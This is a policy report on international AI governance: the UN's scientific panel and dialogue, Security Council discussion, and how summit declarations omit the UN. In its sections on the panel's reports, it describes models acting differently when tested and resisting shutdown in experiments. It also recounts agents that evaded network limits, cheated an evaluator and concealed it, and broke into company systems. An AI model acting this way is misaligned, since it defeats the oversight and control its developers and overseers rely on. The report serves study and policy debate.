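# Whether the UN and other international institutions should help govern advanced AI, and why recent summit declarations leave them out

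## What international governance of AI means and which bodies could do it

International governance of artificial intelligence means the rules, institutions and shared practices through which governments try to manage AI together. Much of the argument about it in 2026 concerns the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of all its members on the subject. The declaration that governments endorsed at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 mentions neither, and the United States has asked the G20, a club of large economies, not to create new bodies for AI. How much this matters depends on what the UN and other bodies could do.

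### Frontier AI and why its effects cross borders

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them. A single general-purpose model can write software, explain a medical paper and draft a contract. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can run code or use websites and complete long tasks by itself. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses "advanced AI" in nearly the same sense, for systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available, and notes that only a handful of companies build them. Most of those companies are American or Chinese.

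Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that adopts it. However strictly a country regulates its own developers, its citizens can still use foreign models, and someone abroad can use a foreign model against it, for instance to write malicious code that attacks its power grid. They added that a government that expects great strategic gains from AI has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly, and that fear of falling behind a rival strengthens that reason.

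The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its experts pointed out that national rules end at the border, while the minerals, data and computing power behind AI come from all over the world. They also thought the leading companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone.

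Some of the harms cited in this debate have little to do with the most advanced AI. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke gives the example of cancer-detection software that was trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnoses patients with darker skin elsewhere. Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. A health ministry with good advice could prevent this harm by refusing to buy the software, but it has no such choice about a cyberattack. The case for international action is therefore stronger for some risks than for others, and it does not settle which body should act.

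### Six functions of governance

"Governing" AI covers at least six functions:

- Assessing evidence. Example: a panel of scientists publishes a yearly report on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry.
- Building agreement. Example: ministers from every UN member meet to compare their laws and look for common ground.
- Setting standards. Example: experts agree on one test for whether a model helps people to make chemical weapons.
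- Verification, or checking that a state or company does what it has promised. Example: inspectors confirm that a developer really ran that test before releasing its model.
- Responding to incidents. Example: a government finds an AI agent inside its hospital networks and warns other governments the same day.
- Sharing access and benefits. Example: an international fund pays for computing time at universities in poorer countries.

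Other writers divide governance into different functions. Ho and colleagues list eight, including joint development of frontier AI and control over its inputs, such as chips, but do not list incident response separately. The Advisory Body lists seven and ranks them by institutional "hardness", from scanning for new developments, the softest, to compliance and accountability, the hardest.

That ranking matters because international bodies already do a fair amount of the soft work and almost none of the hard. By the Advisory Body's count, four large standards organisations had published 117 AI-related standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, though they had no agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety". On verification, Ho and colleagues found little international oversight or certification when they surveyed the field in 2023, and they expected monitoring across major geopolitical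 divides to be very difficult. Even joint assessment of frontier risks involves only a few countries, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

One can consistently accept some governance functions and reject others, and the Advisory Body came close to doing so. It called the need for global governance "irrefutable" and proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund. But it reported from its consultations that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require states to take on treaty obligations, and that the case for building these functions into an institution "was not yet made". Some of the people it consulted disagreed and wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body also wrote that the UN need not perform every function itself.

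The functions can also conflict. Spreading powerful models to poorer countries makes it harder to keep those models from people who would misuse them, because a general-purpose system that helps a chemist can also help a poisoner. But Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that offering states a share in the technology could persuade them to join a regime with rules. Some functions also depend on others. Inspectors cannot check a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" until somebody has settled what the test is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends roughly this order: a shared vocabulary of risk, then comparable criteria for evaluation, with verification and incident response connected to them.

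Whether the UN should have a role is therefore six separate questions, and the right participants differ among them. A scientific report benefits from the trust of as many countries as possible, whereas inspections of frontier developers depend most on the few states where those developers work.

### What can bind a state

The UN's main organs have very different powers. Under the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, the General Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations on it. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, but important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting. States can generally ignore a resolution without breaking international law. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) instead emphasises the political and moral force of a body in which all states vote on equal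 terms. That force exists but is hard to measure. In March 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, but it does not legally require any government to change anything.

The General Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can create subsidiary bodies, so it was able to set up the UN's new AI dialogue by resolution, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts. National parliaments did not have to approve a treaty.

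The Security Council can go much further, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. If the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can order members to cut trade or communications with a state, and it can authorise force if those measures are not enough. The Council itself decides whether a dangerous AI system is such a threat. But any such decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto a measure against its own AI companies.

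The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through the Council's enforcement measures. Licensing a country's AI companies looks like a domestic matter, at least until that country accepts an international obligation on licensing.

States usually create binding international obligations through treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty as a written agreement under international law by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, whatever its title. Signing a major treaty is usually only a first step. The state then ratifies it, formally consenting to its obligations, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty must also enter into force.

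Governments can sign a treaty long before it binds them. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (2026). By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention binds nobody yet because it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

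According to the United Nations guide, governments often call a text a "declaration" to signal that they do not intend it to be binding. A declaration can still be a treaty if the parties intend it to be, as the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong was. The declarations of the AI summits are political texts. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but no court can hold it to account.

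Some binding international law is relevant to AI, though most of it predates current systems. The Advisory Body counted 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, but what they mean for AI still has to be worked out. It also found 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding.

### The bodies that could do the work

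Nine bodies come up repeatedly in the debate. They include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology; UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares and coordinates economic policy.

| Body | Members | Powers that matter for AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Recommends; approves the UN budget; can create UN bodies |
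| UN Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent with a veto | Can bind all UN members in response to threats to the peace |
| ITU | Nearly every state | Publishes voluntary technical standards |
| UNESCO | Nearly every state | Adopts recommendations, such as its 2021 text on AI ethics |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies; China is not a member | Publishes principles and policy research; its 2019 AI principles are voluntary |
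| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join some of its treaties | Drafts treaties that bind the states that ratify them |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Issues joint political statements |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Issues joint political statements |
| AI summit series | Whomever the host invites | Issues political declarations; prompts voluntary pledges by companies |

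Only the Security Council can impose an obligation on an unwilling state, and the two leading AI powers both hold a veto there. In the other bodies, rules for frontier AI need the consent of the states where its developers work.

International AI governance initiatives outside the UN have had a narrow reach. The Advisory Body examined seven of them, including the OECD and G20 principles and the first two AI summits, and found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. However, its count only runs to 2024, and the summits have grown considerably since then.

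### How the AI summit series works

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027. States usually set up an organisation first, and its secretariat, or permanent administrative office, then calls the meetings. Velasco and colleagues observe that the AI summits started without an organisation and that none has been created since. The G7 and G20 also have no formal secretariat, but they have settled memberships and rotating presidencies.

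The host of each AI summit sets the agenda, chooses the guests and decides what the summit should produce. Britain invited 28 participants, including the European Union, to the first day at Bletchley and a smaller group to a leaders' session on the second. The same 28 returned for the Seoul summit. The New Delhi summit was far larger. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration.

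The summit's host decides to produce the declaration, so the host's officials draft it and negotiate the text with the governments whose endorsement they want. A reference to the UN can be missing because the host never included it or because another government objected, and the final text alone does not show which.

Each host has also steered the summits towards its own interests. Bletchley focused on the risks of frontier AI, and Seoul produced a commitment to a network of government AI safety institutes. Paris focused on investment and adoption, and India put the concerns of developing countries at the centre, as Oweke recounts in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*.

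Velasco and colleagues think this looseness helped at first, because a host with its prestige at stake works hard to get results. Only half a year after Bletchley, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed voluntary safety commitments at Seoul. This judgement partly reflects the views of insiders, since the memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Hickok and colleagues, who want a larger role for civil society, stress the drawback that nobody is responsible for checking at one summit whether governments kept the promises they made at the last.

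By July 2026 the summit series still had informal structures, agendas that the host controls and an "ad hoc secretariat", according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the Geneva summit (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*). The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials are also considering how to give the series a more permanent form without duplicating the UN dialogue.

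## What the UN has set up for AI so far

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel and the dialogue that Swiss officials want to avoid duplicating. UN members took about two years to agree on them and left much of the detail open.

### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. In September 2024, its experts proposed a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. According to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), the panel would brief governments on emerging risks, identify research needs and look for ways to use AI against hunger and poverty.

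By then the General Assembly had begun to pass resolutions on AI. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024. China led the second, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, in July 2024. Both passed without a vote, and neither created an institution. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the Assembly adopted another resolution in December 2024, on AI in the military domain. The UN has kept military AI separate, and the panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

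All 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and committed in it to create a new panel and a new dialogue, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, and it left the design of both to further talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led.

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's independence was one of the difficult issues in those talks. His side wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which a government might influence the science. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the experts from technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because those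 agencies compete with one another for mandates and shrinking donations. The negotiators could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they settled for a vague text that left them out.

The Assembly adopted that text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have demanded a vote, as it did that same morning on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it alone voted against. It let the AI resolution pass, and its open opposition came six months later.

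### How the panel works

The UN advertised for members through an open call. Its *Open Call for Candidates* specified that the posts are unpaid and that members serve in a personal capacity. There were more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly.

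The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026. The United States had requested a recorded vote, and its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour.

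Few of Washington's allies followed it. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine also joined the statement, and its delegate said it had abstained over the Russian expert on the list, whom it considered too close to Russian state institutions. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. In July, critics complained that the panel had not done so.

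The members serve until 11 February 2029. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and governments approve its summaries. The UN's AI panel must report every year and can issue short thematic briefs in between, which get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, rather than an assembly of governments, write its rules. These arrangements make the panel faster than the IPCC and its reports harder for governments to edit, but they also leave the panel to design its own safeguards.

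In June, Bengio and Ressa described the panel's working method to the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole panel met weekly, mostly online, and a smaller editorial group handled urgent decisions. Everything in the final text needed broad agreement. Ressa said this pushes a text towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Such a cautious text is hard to dismiss as alarmist, but readers cannot see which stronger or weaker claims individual members would have made.

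### Why the co-chairs make no recommendations

The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It cannot set rules or enforce standards, as UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains. According to an automatic UN transcript of the press conference for the first report, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not taken a position on whether an international body should examine AI models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and that doing so would make its work very politicised and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

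The reasoning is sensible for a body that the United States voted against. But evidence and advice are harder to separate than the co-chairs suggested. In their July report the experts wrote that national AI safety institutes "may help" to build capacity, and said much the same of a Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. They also assumed that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. That is a political judgement, and a government that wants to keep the UN out of AI will not accept it as science.

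### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Geneva dialogue opened. Its members wrote the report in about six weeks, using data up to May. Their first full report is due in 2027.

They found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

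Testing had not kept pace. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models also seem to recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In laboratory experiments, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

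In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. This concentration helps explain why many governments want a forum where they have a voice. But a rule that both the United States and China rejected would not cover 90% of the computing power in those clusters, even if every other country accepted it.

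The panel was more cautious about the economy. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The experts took the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effects. They drew a similar lesson from India, where AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already in place to treat the patients it found.

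The United Nations (2026) announcement of the report gave most prominence to what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they regulate, but they may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. A yearly report can shorten that delay but not remove it, because the field changes so quickly that Ressa remarked at the launch that May already felt like a while ago.

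### The brief on AI agents

The panel's first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, covers one incident. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

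In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system had now come together in a real one: a goal that conflicts with what humans want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that agents may develop goals during today's training that nobody gave them, and may then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not show that humans could stop more capable ones.

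The panel wrote in its brief that failures of this kind can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It therefore described how aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk fields report incidents and arrange independent scrutiny, and offered these practices to governments as options. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Security Council, which uses similar language, met on the subject two days later.

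### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the July report appeared, Tech Policy Press published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). In it, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence from either industry or governments. They began with the panel's funding. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but does not disclose amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. The World Health Organization, by contrast, discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports.

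Their other objections concern method:

- The panel's mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but readers of the report find a "smoothed" consensus and a note that no member need endorse every point.
- The panel criticises companies for assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them.
- The report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members study, without an account of how the panel ranked its topics.

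Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. They asked for a published method, visible disagreements, full declarations of interest with a standing committee to manage conflicts, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. They are not hostile to the project either. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel. The complaint about evidence seems the weakest, since the benchmark scores in the report come from Epoch AI, a research organisation outside the AI companies. The complaint about hidden disagreement is stronger, because Ressa herself described how negotiation moved the text towards the centre.

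The panel does not appear to have answered these points individually, but some official statements are relevant. In the July report, the members declared that they had exercised full discretion over its content. In a September press release, the United Nations added that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that findings need no UN review or approval. If so, the text does not go through the line-by-line government editing that the IPCC's summaries do. But these assurances do not cover donations or members' private interests. The UN also confirmed in the press release that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although governments had been unwilling to place it there, according to Oweke.

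Later that month, the UN came closer to a concession by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Ahmed reported close links between the panel and donors who had also financed the AI companies it assesses.

In October, three of the July critics objected to the brief on agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They wrote that by treating the break-in mainly as a problem of misaligned models, the panel drew attention away from the company's failures of security and oversight and from its legal liability. The panel had discussed both neglected security and liability, so the disagreement is about emphasis. It still has practical consequences,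 because a government that sees a corporate failure will turn to its courts, while one that sees an unsolved scientific problem has more reason to want international research and monitoring. The critics also still complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, calls the UN's AI panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already work on the same issues. But neither agency has a standing mandate to regularly assess the state and risks of AI.

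### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Every UN member could take part, and 163 sent delegations, by Stokel-Walker's count. Companies, academics and civil society groups also attended. Estimates of total attendance range from just over 3,000 to nearly 4,000. Plenary sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights with human oversight. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser.

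The preceding six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, and many lack the computers and trained staff to use AI well, which probably explains much of the difference. The ranking covers only those who chose to write in, so it is weak evidence of what the public in any country wants. But it suggests that a UN process in which governments decide will spend much of its effort on access to AI, even if many of the experts and campaigners around it would prefer to discuss risk.

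The dialogue was never meant to produce rules. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said at the opening that the objective was to understand differences better and identify areas of convergence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The most concrete proposals came from Guterres, who spoke for himself and not for the member states:

- He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks.
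- He proposed a child safety pledge, under which no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific tests and independent oversight.
- He reported that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a new network on AI capacity-building.
- He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies another result, a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. This reading may be generous, because in the programme attached to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, "Dialogue of Dialogues" is the title of the last plenary session, a moderated exchange of views. Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United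 States or China. It sees more promise in modest technical work among other countries, such as Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents.

UN agencies also used the meeting to relaunch an online directory of their AI work. Of the 623 capacity-building projects that UNESCO's representative described there, only 87 involved more than one UN body. This fits Oweke's description of a fragmented system whose agencies compete for money.

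Participants at a later Brookings discussion were mostly positive about Geneva. Several saw a first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, though others found the talk abstract. They also noted that the panel has a three-year term, while the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. Unless governments extend the dialogue, the panel will continue for almost two years after the last meeting its reports were supposed to inform. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that governments can review both bodies only in 2027 or 2028, and that this would be the time to let the bodies start work on norms and principles. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General cannot abolish the dialogue, because it is based on an Assembly resolution, but could give it a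 lower priority.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council has discussed AI several times without deciding what its role should be. South Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement committing to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. The Stimson Center attributes the statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should play any part in AI governance.

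On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). World leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, where 128 of 194 speeches that month mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

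France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dual-use knowledge, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council already deals with weapons in those fields, so this claim was narrower and easier to defend than the claim that AI in general threatens the peace. The argument applies less well to an AI agent that breaks out of a test by itself, because nobody in that case is seeking a weapon.

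The meeting was a briefing, in which invited speakers inform the Council and members state their positions. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China took opposite positions in response to France, and that the American speaker warned against any drift towards global governance. There is no sign that the Council took a decision. It did not declare advanced AI a threat to the peace, the first step towards using its binding powers.

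### What the UN now does

The UN clearly performs one of the six functions of governance, assessing evidence. It partly performs three others and has no system for verification or for responding to incidents.

| Function | What the UN does as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Yes. The panel reports every year and issues briefs in between. |
| Building agreement | In part. Governments have met once and will meet once more; they have agreed no common rules for frontier AI. |
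| Setting standards | In part. The ITU publishes voluntary technical standards and UNESCO has a recommendation on ethics; neither body sets binding safety tests for frontier models. |
| Verification | No. No UN body inspects AI developers or checks their promises. |
| Responding to incidents | No. The panel analysed the Hugging Face break-in two months afterwards, but the UN has no system for warning governments while an incident is under way. |
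| Sharing access and benefits | In part. UN agencies offer training and advice; the Global Fund for AI was still a proposal when the dialogue met. |

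## What the summit declarations say about the UN, and what they omit

A week after the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, 87 states endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi that does not mention the panel. Many of them had just supported it. The European Union, for example, welcomed the panel on 12 February 2026, and the EU and all 27 of its members then endorsed the New Delhi text, dated 19 February. Several commentators concluded that the summit had sidelined or excluded the UN, but "exclusion" can describe quite different events, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

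### Four things "exclusion" can mean

Someone who claims that a declaration excludes the UN could mean any of these:

- The UN was never in the draft. The proof would be the host's first version. Even that would leave the motive open, because a host may leave something out to keep the text short, or because it expects another government to object.
- Negotiators struck the UN out. Showing this takes two versions of the text, an earlier one with the reference and a later one without it. To learn which government asked for the change, one would also need a marked-up draft or the word of somebody who was in the room.
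- Negotiators replaced the UN with a vague phrase such as "relevant international initiatives". Here too one would have to compare two versions. The phrase by itself proves little, since diplomats often write that way from the start.
- The text names the UN, and some states refuse to sign it. The final text and the list of signatories show that much. Whether the UN was the reason is harder to establish, because a declaration usually contains several things that a government might dislike.

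If a government had a reference to the UN removed from the draft, it cared enough to bargain over it. If the host never included one, other governments may have had no view, or may have noticed the omission and decided it was not worth contesting.

### Six declarations compared

The table covers the four AI summits so far and the late 2026 meetings of two economic forums, the G20 and APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation). APEC has 21 member economies around the Pacific, including the United States, China and Russia.

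| Text | References to the UN | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The UN's Sustainable Development Goals; otherwise "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | The UN and its bodies, the General Assembly's first AI resolution, the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the Advisory Body | Ten countries, including the US but not China, and the EU |
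| Paris statement, February 2025 | General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation, the panel and the dialogue | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU; not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None; "existing international and other initiatives" | 87 states, including the US, the UK, China and Russia, with the EU and one UN agency |
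| G20 ministers' statement and Carolina Principles, September 2026 | None; "engagement in international discussions" | The G20 ministers present, by consensus |
| APEC leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | None | APEC's leaders, by consensus |

The Bletchley declaration is weak evidence of anyone's attitude to the UN's AI bodies, because neither the panel nor the dialogue existed in 2023. The UK government (2023) presented it as a first shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* says AI could help achieve the UN's development goals, and leaves the question of who should govern AI to existing forums in general.

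The Seoul Declaration, issued six months later, was much more specific. It welcomed the General Assembly resolution that the United States had led that March and looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report. The American government of the time was therefore willing to endorse a summit text with several friendly references to the UN.

The references were strongest in Paris. Transformer's *Leaked: this is the AI Action Summit statement* (2025) contains a full draft dated 30 January 2025, twelve days before the summit ended. In it, the participants acknowledged existing work on AI, starting with the General Assembly's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, then that of UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. They also "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the UN dialogue and the scientific panel, and promised to avoid duplicating existing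 efforts. Both passages remained in the signed statement.

A year later, all of this was gone.

### The New Delhi text

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration is short and cautious. In most of its seven thematic parts, which cover subjects including access to computing resources, skills and energy efficiency, governments "take note" of a new charter, platform or set of principles. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "multilateral". It comes closest to mentioning the UN in the preamble, where governments undertake to foster a shared understanding of AI "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" and "while respecting national sovereignty".

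The declaration does not name any other outside organisation either, including the OECD, the G7 and the G20, nor does it mention the three earlier summits in the same series. This makes it harder to argue that somebody singled out the UN, but does not rule that out. For a negotiator who wanted to omit the UN, the least conspicuous way would be to remove the whole list, because a paragraph that thanked the OECD and left out the UN would have started an argument.

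If the drafters deleted a reference to the UN, they did so by 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the final text. On that day, the Council of the EU's secretariat sent national officials a working paper containing an earlier version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It has no reference to the UN and matches the final declaration almost word for word. Between the two versions, the drafters corrected some English ("complimentarily" became "complementarity"), removed a blank space for the number of countries, and widened the heading above the signatures from "Endorsing countries" to "Endorsing countries/international organizations".

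The cover page of the Council's paper describes the attached text as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. If a government had the UN struck out, it must have done so before this version was finished. Only an earlier version or a negotiator's account could show whether that happened. Without either, the New Delhi text is compatible with three of the four meanings of exclusion. It rules out the fourth, refusing to sign a reference to the UN, because it contains no such reference.

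Somebody probably decided to leave the UN out, though the evidence is limited and circumstantial. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and endorsed its statement, so Indian officials already had agreed wording on the panel and the dialogue that they could copy. The General Assembly was also about to vote on the panel's members while the draft was circulating. The decision may have come from an Indian official who wanted every large power to endorse the declaration and already knew what Washington would object to. In that case, no government would have had to ask for a deletion.

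The vague phrase "existing international and other initiatives" is not strong evidence that the drafters deliberately left out the UN, because it is very close to the wording used at Bletchley, when there were no UN bodies for AI to leave out. The drafters may have used it to replace something more specific, or they may have followed the kind of wording the summits had used from the beginning.

In CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, the public-policy specialist James Görgen writes that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was reluctant to sign the declaration because it mentioned neither multilateralism nor the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. Görgen gives no source beyond "it is known". If his account is right, the governments involved could see the omission, and Brazil did not think it worth refusing to sign over. The account does not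 show that an earlier draft had mentioned either.

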